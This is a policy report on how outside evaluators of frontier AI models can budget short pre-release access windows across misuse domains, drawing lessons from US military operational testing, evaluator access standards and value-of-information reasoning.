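# Allocating limited evaluator time across dangerous capability tests for frontier AI models

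## What evaluators test for and what military testing offers them

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators sort the harms into misuse domains, which are classes of harm that people could cause with a model's help, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack or harmful manipulation. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Outside evaluators do much of their testing in an access window, the period in which they can use a model before its release. The window is often only days or weeks long, so the natural unit of effort is the person-day, which is one evaluator working for one day.

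Armed forces have long faced a version of this problem, because they must judge expensive weapons from a handful of trials by a fixed date. The United States has built laws, institutions and statistical methods for doing so, but only some of this transfers to AI models.

### Who tests, and what depends on the result

Developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research test them from outside. Britain's institute is the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its US counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluators can check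 a company's safety claims without a conflict of interest, and that a state body can bring in national security expertise. The institute also considers the science too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe based on such tests.

Developers make most of the decisions. Companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or another decision. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making and deploying a biological or chemical weapon.

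The developer then has to determine whether its model crosses the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual methods. The easiest is to show that the new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged safe to release. If it doesn't, the developer can look for a bottleneck, a skill that attackers need and the model can't supply, such as hands-on laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and measure how far people get with and without the model. Some frameworks require particular safeguards for a model over the threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

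Automated question sets are the quickest tests to run. The model answers questions in a domain, and a second language model grades the open-ended answers against an expert-written rubric. Agent tasks give the model a goal and a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. In a common cyber format, the model must find a "flag" that the testers hid in a computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe how far the model will help with something harmful. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It comes closest to measuring what evaluators want to know, but it takes so long that the AI Security Institute thinks running one for every capability of concern is impractical.

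None of these tests measures a model's ability directly. The score depends on elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, longer runs, repeated attempts or further training. It also depends on which version of the model is tested. A low score may only mean that the model refused, so evaluators like to have a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They may also receive a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, that differs from the model the public eventually gets.

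### The Sergeant York

Military testers do two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, they look for faults and check whether a system meets its specifications while it is still being developed, mostly under controlled conditions. In operational testing, they use realistic users, tasks and conditions to learn how the system will perform in use. The Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun, finished both kinds of test in the first half of 1985, with very different results.

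The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft gun with twin radar-directed 40-millimeter cannon and a crew of three, meant to protect ground forces from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for $4.04 billion and wanted them fast. GAO, Congress's audit office, recounts in *Sergeant York* (1986) that the contract tied each production order to a calendar date rather than to any demonstration that the gun worked. In the six-month developmental test, the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications the Army tested. Army evaluators thought seven of the 22 misses were particularly significant, including target detection.

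The operational test ended in June, a month after the developmental one. The Army judged that the gun did significantly better than the weapon it would replace, with some shortcomings still to correct. The Pentagon's independent test director called it a marginal improvement over other available weapons, ineffective in its mission and too often out of order to be suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense accepted the director's view and canceled the program that August, after the Army had received 64 guns. The contractor's warranty illustrates the difference between the two tests, because Ford Aerospace guaranteed that the gun would meet its specifications under controlled conditions but not on a battlefield with weather, terrain and enemy countermeasures.

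A much shorter test had already given some warning. In 1984, on the Secretary's orders, testers put three guns through five days of trials at Fort Bliss, Texas. Connor (1984), testifying to the Senate for GAO, reported that the gun hit moving targets and could track several aircraft at once, but that the testers saw shortcomings in its reliability and ability to keep up with tanks. The crews had limited training, and the test lacked normal tactics and spare parts. Five days under those conditions couldn't settle whether the gun was fit for combat, but they were enough to raise the reliability problem that later contributed to its cancellation.

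### Why the tester does not work for the program

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, less than two years before the director disagreed with the Army. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress was responding to reports that the officials who acquired weapons had conflicts of interest in overseeing the tests, and that new systems were performing poorly in the field.

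Even well-intentioned program managers face this conflict. They earn promotion by getting a program to its next milestone, so they have reason to protect the schedule, put off fixing faults and keep unfavorable data to themselves. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) adds that the programs in most trouble may have the smallest test budgets, because development uses up the money. The Sergeant York is a small example of how incomplete the information that reaches decision makers can be. The Army planned a durability test of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles, but the gun fired about 3,600 rounds and traveled less than 300 miles. Connor told the Senate that the data sheet for Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned.

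The remedy was to make the director legally independent of all acquisition officials and to back that independence with specific powers. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the director can go to the Secretary without anyone's approval, place observers at any operational test, and see any Defense Department records and data the director considers necessary. Another section of the U.S. Code bars contractors who helped develop or build a system from setting the criteria for its operational evaluation. A major program also can't move past low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete.

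GAO looked at 13 weapon systems to see what this achieved. In eight of them, DOT&E pressed for more testing and got it, and in five it reached a different conclusion from the military service. Program officials often thought the extra work was unwise. The law also doesn't ensure that DOT&E has enough staff. A 1987 audit found that some DOT&E reports repeated the services' own documents word for word, which DOT&E officials blamed on understaffing.

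That problem returned in 2025, when the Defense Department cut its weapons testing office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and the list of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. These figures come from a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts, but they rest on an audit. That audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office has since removed its public reports from its website. The statute and the office's older record are more useful precedents for AI evaluators than the office as it now stands.

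### The problem both kinds of tester share

The National Research Council invented a case that resembles testing an AI model before release. A major has to test QZ3, an upgrade of an older system, before a production decision worth more than $5 billion. Four kinds of threat, three types of engagement and three environments make 36 scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of user, task and conditions. The budget allows at most 75 runs, about two per scenario. The major has to judge 15 measures of performance and has less than two years to finish.

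One component must fail no more than once in 2,000 hours, but the whole test lasts only 600 hours. If failures come at a constant rate, a component that just meets the requirement has a 74 percent chance of getting through the test without a failure (e^−0.3). A component that fails twice as often has a 55 percent chance (e^−0.6), so a test without failures does little to distinguish the two. The test has little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect is real.

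An outside evaluator of a model also faces a high-stakes decision, a deadline set by someone else, many conditions and few trials. Four misuse domains, three levels of user skill and three sets of tools (illustrative numbers) again make 36 scenarios. Evaluators can repeat automated runs, but expert time is more limited. Red-teamers at the AI Security Institute usually test each scenario once, while the major had two trials for each.

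### Where a model is not a weapon

Weapon testers start from a written requirement, and the law requires them to test for use by "typical military users". They often summarize the result as an average. A missile with a required hit rate of 0.80 passes if its average hit rate across scenarios, weighted by frequency and military importance, is at least 0.80. Evaluators of a model want to know the most harm it could enable, which is closer to a maximum than an average. Suppose there are ten scenarios of equal weight. A missile that hits 90 percent of the time in nine of them and never in the tenth averages 0.81 and passes. If a model succeeds 90 percent of the time in one scenario and always fails in the other nine, its average is only 0.09, but the result that matters to evaluators is the 90 percent success rate in that one scenario.

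Military testing and AI evaluation also differ in who benefits from a badly run test. When testers handle a weapon badly, it gets a low score, and the program office will complain until they do it properly. A model that evaluators handle badly also gets a low score, but this counts in favor of release, so nobody with a stake in the release date has a reason to object.

Military testers can have a gun crew shoot at a target aircraft, but evaluators can't directly test whether a model helps with mass-casualty weapons. They have to use safer proxy tasks, and someone then has to show that the proxies predict the danger.

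Models change more than weapons do. A developer may keep training while the evaluators work, and may hand over a new checkpoint or change the safeguards halfway through, so that the early results describe a model nobody will release. Changes continue after the tests, and the AI Security Institute lists new tools, longer context windows and access to fine-tuning among the reasons to test again. The people who would misuse a model also adapt, as enemies do to weapons. The Sergeant York's testers, for example, tried it against electronic countermeasures. But an enemy seldom gets to practice on the weapon itself, whereas misusers of a released model can try it repeatedly, share what works and wait for someone to publish a better scaffold.

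Outside evaluators usually lack the director's legal right to records, data and a place at the test. American government testers depend on agreements with the companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* describes those signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which greatly helps elicitation, but the choice is theirs. The testing framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 is also voluntary, and Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date.

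Evaluators' political independence matters as well as their independence from the company. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

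### Which methods carry over

The defense sources were not writing about AI models, so applying their methods to model evaluation is an inference, and some methods transfer better than others. Pass-or-fail certification against an average does not transfer. But the National Research Council gave operational testing a second purpose, finding serious deficiencies before full production, and recommended putting more weight on it. Model evaluators do much the same thing, except that they look for dangerous abilities instead of deficiencies. The council also asked whether testers should try 25 tons when a system must deliver a payload of 20. Testers who do so learn a little less about performance at 20 tons but something about the system's limit. Evaluators looking for the most a model can do should usually accept that tradeoff and use harder tasks, better tools and a wider spread of scenarios.

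Military testing's planning methods carry over almost unchanged because they deal with having few trials, whatever is being tested. Testers first write down the decision the test serves and the factors likely to change the result. Then they concentrate their runs on conditions where performance varies. A missile nearly always hits at short range and nearly always misses at long range, so testers learn little from trials at either extreme. For an AI model, the equivalent is to concentrate on tasks it solves only some of the time. Testers also compare the variation within a scenario with the variation between scenarios. When repeated runs of one scenario agree, they can use fewer repeats and more scenarios.

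Model evaluators can borrow screening tests from military testing, but with caution. A screening test is a quick, cheap test that helps evaluators decide where to use slower, more expensive ones. The council wanted small preliminary trials mainly to plan the big one. A model evaluator may instead use a screening test to drop a domain altogether, and if the test misses an ability, the model will seem safer than it is.

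Side-by-side comparison is the military testing method that transfers best to AI evaluation. When the Army tested its new Longbow Apache helicopter, DOT&E insisted on sending a company with the older Apache through the same exercises. GAO reports 300 "instances of lethality" for the new helicopter and 75 for the older one, with no friendly-fire incidents for the new helicopter and 34 for the older one. The figure of 300 would have meant little without the older helicopter's results. An uplift study has the same design, comparing people who use an AI model with people who use ordinary internet search.

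The director's legal powers are the part of military testing that evaluators can't copy through better methods. But when evaluators negotiate access, they can ask for some of what such powers would provide: a checkpoint that stays fixed, a helpful-only model, the developer's own test records, and freedom to publish their findings.

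## How much time and access evaluators get

Most outside evaluators whose access time is public had the new model for between three working days and three weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists these access periods up to April 2026. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to search evaluators' reports and system cards (the reports developers publish with their models), then spot-checked and corrected the results. The list leaves out every model for which nobody published a duration, so it may not represent the industry.

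These are its main entries for institutes and independent groups. The last column counts weekdays from the reported dates and ignores public holidays.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | about 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
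| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | about 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | about 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | less than a week | at most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | about 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
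| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

OpenAI's system card reported 15 days for o3, while METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, which seems likely.

In other evaluations, the difference between calendar time and working time matters more. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, but shared preliminary results on August 1, so work in the last week could not affect them. The US center had a one-week window on Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo Research received its first Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second one that Monday. The model launched on February 5, but Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than those dates suggest, and it issued no formal assessment.

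The published figures don't establish that access windows have been shrinking. OpenAI's red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, and Google's outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". But OpenAI didn't publish how long each red-teamer had access, and the snapshots kept changing, so the comparison with the week METR had is poor. The AI Security Institute's drop from eight days to three working days between two Claude releases is better documented, but two releases are too few to show a trend.

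### Twenty business days

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a figure for how much time is enough for evaluators. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, and companies can sign it as one way of meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires a signatory to give the people who test its model adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers must have the information they need, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. The signatory must provide enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and enough engineering help to catch software bugs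 and refusals that would lower scores. Staffing must be adequate, although a signatory that hires outside evaluators may rely on their assurance that it is. Testers also need time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period.

Appendix 3.5 gives outside evaluators the same terms. A signatory must appoint them unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or unless it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It also must not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

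The wording gives 20 business days as an example of what suits "most" risks and methods, so a company could argue that its case is an exception. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the figure more strictly, as a minimum that signatories must meet.

The example also refers to the time appropriate for a given risk and a given method. Read literally, this means that a team that spends 20 days on cyberattack needs another 20 for biological weapons. Four specialist teams could work in parallel and finish in the same month, but six people covering all four domains would get much less done in 20 days.

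AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives nearly the same number. According to the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess substantially novel systems. Charnock and colleagues describe the standard as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to test the characteristics they are evaluating and, where relevant, should also receive the system prompt, the developer's own results and any known vulnerabilities. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

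METR's window on GPT-5 is the only one in the table that comes close. Twenty weekdays passed between the first checkpoint and the day before release, and 17 of them fell on or before the day METR shared its preliminary results.

### Access levels and what a short window rules out

The value of evaluators' time depends on what they can do with the model. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining depth of access, amount of information and length of time.

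At Access Level 1, evaluators have black-box access, so they can send the model prompts and read its responses. They also get checkpoints, a helpful-only model and basic facts such as the system prompt and which topics the developer excluded from training, and they can switch off the input and output filters. Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it picks its next word and see the probability it gave to each word it produced. At Access Level 3, evaluators have white-box access, so they can read and alter the model's internal activations, and they also see the developer's full test reports and transcripts. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, and more than 20 at Level 3.

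Charnock and colleagues would use Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for a significant jump in capability, and Level 3 for a leap in capability or when the release decision depends on the results. They think companies could offer Level 2 today. They found no frontier company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

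Charnock and colleagues match Level 1 to what the Code calls "best practice", yet nearly every window in the table is shorter than the 20 days Level 1 requires. They are also a little inconsistent about time. They describe Level 1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests, and Level 2 evaluators as having enough, but set the same minimum for both.

They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run public benchmarks, try known prompting techniques and catch obvious vulnerabilities, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. A low score is then hard to interpret, because evaluators haven't had time to check whether the model lacks the capability or the test was flawed. Short windows can also produce false alarms, since evaluators may not have time to re-run a test that gave a surprising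 result.

This holds for work that begins on the day access begins, but evaluators can do much of it earlier by writing tasks and debugging their software on a public model. They can't prepare for the new model's quirks, such as formatting commands in a way the scaffold rejects. A short window therefore limits a prepared team less than an unprepared one, but it still limits the prepared team, mostly in elicitation.

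Charnock and colleagues also assume that staff numbers stay the same, so a longer window means more expert hours. A bigger team could partly make up for a shorter window, but it couldn't speed up work that has to happen in order, such as running a test, finding a bug, fixing it and running the test again.

Deeper access can also reduce the time evaluators need. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering a short multiple-choice question correctly. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 25 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 25). An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to read off the 30 percent from a single query. This does little for a long agent task, because success depends on hundreds of steps and the evaluator has to run the task to see whether the model succeeds. Extra documents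 are less useful in a short window because nobody has time to read them.

### Why developers keep windows short

The most obvious reason evaluators get limited time is the release date. A month of outside testing either delays the launch or has to start before the model is finished.

The developers' best argument is probably that models keep changing before release, as Charnock and colleagues concede, so a long window on an early checkpoint could be less useful than a short one on the final model. The obvious compromise is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat a small set of tests on the last one. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days, which is very little time for both steps.

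Giving evaluators access creates security risks, but these depend more on the depth of access than on its length. Someone who can see word probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture. Someone who can fine-tune the model or inspect its filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge could leak. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Extending access from five days to fifteen adds little to any of these risks. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and point to safeguards that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, non-disclosure agreements and rooms where auditors read documents on site.

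The demand on staff time is harder to dismiss. Someone at the company has to set up the access, monitor its use and answer questions, and the engineers who can do this are often busy with the release. A single liaison would help, and a common standard such as AEF-1 could reduce the time the two sides spend negotiating terms.

These arguments justify a short window for a minor update, and the Code already exempts similarly safe models from outside evaluation. They are much weaker for a model that may have crossed a capability threshold, because a wrong answer then does far more harm than a few weeks' delay.

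### Washington and London in late 2026

In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access to certain models before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

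Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a government that used them all would roughly match the Code's example. But 30 days is a maximum, and there is no minimum. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the tests are cybersecurity assessments, so any testing for biological weapons, chemical weapons or manipulation must be arranged separately.

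Developers can't easily tell in advance which models the order covers, because the benchmark is classified. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. The reasoning is similar to that behind the Pentagon's independent test office. This would add a step to an already crowded period, a drawback that the proposal acknowledges but treats as manageable.

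Britain's AI Security Institute learned in September that its access to new models was fragile. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on September 22. If that's right, the institute had no time with these models before release.

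The administration reversed itself in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters and carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models. That is longer than most of the windows in the table, so a gap of that length can take up all the time available for a pre-release evaluation. Evaluators can still test the model after its launch, but usually only the public version, whose safeguards hide what it can do and whose usage limits may prevent them from collecting enough data.

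Evaluators could also work inside the laboratories. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site evaluation as a way to allow white-box methods with less risk of leaking a model's parameters. Evaluators on site might also lose fewer days to broken connections and unanswered emails. But they would be working on the laboratory's premises and under its rules, which is awkward because their job may require them to disagree with the laboratory.

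### From a window to a budget

METR had about fifteen working days to test o3. An illustrative team of six would have 90 person-days in that time. The same team would have had 18 person-days in the British institute's three-day window on Claude Opus 4.6, and would have 120 in the Code's 20 business days.

The 90 person-days also have to cover connecting the model to the evaluators' software, fixing what breaks and writing up the results. Each working day of delay in getting access to the model removes six person-days, so if access starts on Thursday instead of Monday, the budget falls to 72.

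Money, the developer's rate limit or expert time may run out before the person-days do. Suppose the team wants a model to try 60 agent tasks in one domain ten times each, for 600 attempts. Each attempt uses 20 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and a million tokens costs $5. The rate limit is 500,000 tokens a minute, so one attempt uses the full limit for 40 minutes, and the team can run 36 attempts a day. Only one of the six evaluators knows the domain well enough to judge the transcripts. That person can read for six hours a day and needs half an hour per transcript. All these numbers are illustrative.

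| Limit | Available | Used per attempt | Attempts possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | 90 hours | half an hour | 180 |
| Compute budget | $40,000 | $100 | 400 |
| Rate limit | 19 days of machine time | 40 minutes | 684 |

The number of attempts the team can run and read is the smallest of the three:

attempts = min(H/h, B/c, T/t)

Here H is the expert hours available and h is the hours needed per attempt, B is the compute budget and c is the cost per attempt, and T is the machine time available and t is the machine time per attempt. The answer is 180 attempts, less than a third of what the team wanted.

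The model can keep running on weekends, when the expert is off, so 15 working days from a Monday to a Friday give it 19 days of attempts under the rate limit. If the developer closes access on weekends, the rate limit allows only 540 attempts, and the planned 600 wouldn't fit however much money or expert time the evaluators had.

In this example a larger compute budget would help very little, because the expert can't keep up with the attempts the team can already run. The other five evaluators have 75 person-days between them but can't take over the reading. The team could bring in a second specialist, or use software to grade the attempts and pass on only those worth an expert's time. If the rate limit were the tightest constraint instead, asking the developer to raise it before the window opened would probably help more than hiring a seventh evaluator.

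## Choosing which dangers to test first

A team that can't test every misuse domain thoroughly should start from the decisions its results could affect. For each domain, the evaluators can list the possible results and what the developer or a government would do in response to each. If the response is the same for every result, the test won't change the release, however frightening the domain is.

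In August 2026, a few days of testing led OpenAI to restrict its use of Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High, the level below. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

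The choice of tests depends on whether a developer strengthens its safeguards only after a dangerous ability is proven or whenever the ability can't be ruled out. Evaluators need tests that can prove the ability in the first case, and tests thorough enough that a model's failure is convincing evidence that it lacks the ability in the second. They should find out which standard the developer uses before their access to the model begins.

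The AI Security Institute also uses its results to tell ministers where society needs better defenses. A cyber result that doesn't change the developer's plans might still lead a government to warn hospitals or give defenders early access to the model.

### From a domain to a testable question

The question "Can this model help with biological weapons?" is too broad to test. Evaluators narrow it with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, the steps they would take, and the obstacles they now face. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers work with domain experts to turn each broad domain into detailed scenarios, usually based on historical data and projections of future model capabilities. They then build tests around these scenarios.

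*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists what a dangerous capability test should measure. Evaluators name the harmful outcome, the people who might attempt it and the resources those people already have. They identify which obstacle the model weakens and estimate how much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide the attack becomes. They also record the obstacles that remain and any help the model gives to defenders. A state laboratory and a lone novice may get the same answer from a model, but the laboratory already has the materials and equipment to use it.

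A test's result can depend heavily on the exact question, such as whether a model helps people write a protocol or carry out laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Newer models might help more in the laboratory, but that would still be a different question from whether they help people write protocols.

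OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer can turn a danger threshold into a specific test. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Novices lack hands-on laboratory knowledge, so OpenAI tests whether the model can work out what went wrong in a failed experiment. Scientists wrote 156 questions about 52 unpublished procedures, and OpenAI set an indicative cutoff of 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. Astra scored 48.4 percent. This is good evidence that Astra can troubleshoot on paper as well as most specialists, but weaker evidence about whether it would meaningfully help a novice, because no novices took part.

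Evaluators also need to decide beforehand how to count refusals. Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly on another OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge, which had a cutoff of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90 percent. A team that chose its scoring rule after seeing those numbers could place the model on either side of the cutoff. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results would put a model above each threshold, though it describes this as a long-term goal.

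One question per domain may not be enough. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities in the others.

### Setting the level of test by risk

Once evaluators have specific questions, they need a way to decide how much testing each one deserves. The Pentagon's test office had a simple method for this in DOT&E's *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010). Testers rated each risk by its likelihood and by how badly it would damage the mission, then read the level of test from a grid:

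| Likelihood of failure | Minimal impact | Moderate impact | Severe or catastrophic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Level II | Level III | Level III |
| Possible | Level I | Level II | Level III |
| Negligible | Level I | Level I | Level II |

At Level I, testers relied mainly on data from developmental tests and other existing events. Level II added an independent event at which typical users tried the system under realistic conditions. Level III was a full, dedicated operational test, and DOT&E itself approved the plan and received all the data.

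Under the grid's rules, testers were to rate the likelihood high when in doubt. Each capability got the highest level that any of its risks called for, so several small risks couldn't lower the rating set by a large one. Irreversible changes needed at least Level II. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is also irreversible, because the developer can't recall the copies. By that reasoning, a model with open weights should get more testing before release than one the developer can withdraw.

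The guidelines excluded weapons, and DOT&E doubted that the approach would help much beyond information and business systems, because risks to life are so common elsewhere. The same doubt applies to AI misuse. Biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and manipulation could all have severe consequences, so an evaluator using the grid would put all four in the right-hand column and give each Level II or III. Those levels set a useful minimum but barely help the evaluator rank the four dangers.

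The grid is also no longer in force, because DoD's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) canceled the 2010 guidelines and left it out. The new manual keeps the principle of fitting a test's scope to the risk and extends it to software inside weapons, despite DOT&E's earlier doubt.

### What a test is worth

Likelihood and consequence leave out whether a test could change what anyone does. Decision theorists add this with the value of information. In its simplest form:

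value of a test = probability that it changes the decision × loss avoided by the change

A test prevents harm only if the model is over the threshold, the test detects this, and the developer acts on the result. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being over its cyber threshold, and missing this would cause a loss of 20 on some common scale. A perfect test is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 if the developer always acts on the result. If the test catches only 80 percent of such models and the developer acts on only half of the warnings, the value falls to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 2.4. An evaluator can therefore gain as much from agreeing in advance with the developer on how it will respond as from improving the test.

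The illustrative comparison of four domains below assumes that tests are perfect and that the developer adds stronger safeguards in the first three domains only if a test shows they are needed.

| Domain | Chance that the test changes the decision | Loss avoided | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Manipulation | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Chemical weapons | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 0% | 100 | 0 |

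Cyberattack comes first, although ranking by severity alone would put chemical and biological weapons at the top, and ranking by probability alone would put manipulation there. Biological weapons score zero, even though the model might well be over the threshold, because the developer will apply full safeguards whatever the test shows.

Each value is for a whole test in one domain. The values rank the domains by priority, but the number of days each domain should get also depends on how quickly testing there produces an answer.

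Manipulation might deserve less than 4 at some companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A worrying manipulation result wouldn't cross any threshold in that framework, so evaluators would have to ask who would act on it, perhaps another team at the company or a government.

The value of a test also depends on how much the developer loses by applying safeguards. Suppose cyber safeguards cause a loss of 4 on the same scale, in usefulness and engineering time. Releasing the model without them has an expected loss of 6, so a sensible developer with no test results would apply them. With a perfect test, the developer could skip them in the 70 percent of cases where the model is under the threshold, so the test is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Dangers that look likely and severe can therefore be poor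 subjects for a capability test, because the developer should apply safeguards before the results come in.

### Where the safeguards are already in place

OpenAI made this choice in biology when it launched ChatGPT agent. It treated the product as High in biological and chemical capability and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cyber as well as in biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (November 2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models were again High in biology and chemistry, and Critical in cyber.

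The Frontier Model Forum lists precautionary safeguards among the options for a developer whose model can supply the skills that attackers lack, so the idea isn't unique to OpenAI. But other developers may not use them, or may use them for different domains. Evaluators should get the developer's commitment in writing and check what it covers before they give a domain a zero. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together, so testing whether one of its models reaches High in chemistry may have as little effect on the decision as the same test in biology.

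A presumption about one threshold doesn't settle whether a model has reached a higher one. OpenAI has a Critical level for biology above High, and the Astra system card includes four tests for it, three of them new. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein alter its function. Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.30, against an indicative cutoff of 0.60. In another biological design test with the same cutoff, both models scored about 0.53. Astra didn't reach the cutoff on any of the four tests, but scores on the protein test were rising. A biological test at the Critical level could therefore still change a decision about OpenAI's next model, which another test at the High level almost certainly wouldn't do.

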